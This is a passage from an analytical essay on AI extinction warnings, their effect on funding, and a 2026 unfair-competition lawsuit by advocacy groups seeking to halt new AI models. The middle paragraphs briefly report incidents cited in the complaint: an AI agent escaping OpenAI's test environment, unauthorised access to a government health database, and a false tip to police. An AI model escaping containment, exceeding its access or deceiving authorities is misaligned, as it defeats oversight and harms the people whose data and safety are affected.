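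Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on its August 2023 grants before the spring's warnings could affect them. The critics' organisations might also have grown faster if donors had heard less about extinction. The figures cover a few donors and one government. They make an immediate collapse in funding unlikely, but funding could still have shifted more slowly towards extreme risks.

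### Extinction warnings in court

Four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with threats from new AI models, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They have a legal reason to emphasise the diversion, because California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. They blame the companies' products for the expense, not people who warn about those products.

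The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with what AI agents have already done, including the July escape from OpenAI's test environment, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders on future risks. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

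Critics in 2023 thought such warnings helped companies escape responsibility, but the plaintiffs in this lawsuit cite them as evidence that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. The older quotations may be weak evidence, since Altman made his remark before OpenAI had built anything. A document Anthropic filed with financial regulators that same week is harder to dismiss, because a company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned in it that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover.

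When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of AI cyberattacks, Public Citizen replied with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, which accuses the companies of fighting the safeguards they said were necessary. Public Citizen does not trust the executives it quotes, but it evidently thinks a self-serving warning can still be true, much as Price and Connelly argued in 2023.

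The complaint also disputes the idea of inevitability that Leach found so common in the Senate, arguing that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The groups still have to persuade a judge that a general law on business practices can halt an entire line of research. The executives' estimates are also opinions rather than measurements. Even if the groups win, an order against new models would help an organisation that an AI agent might otherwise have hacked, but not a job applicant whom an existing system has already rejected.
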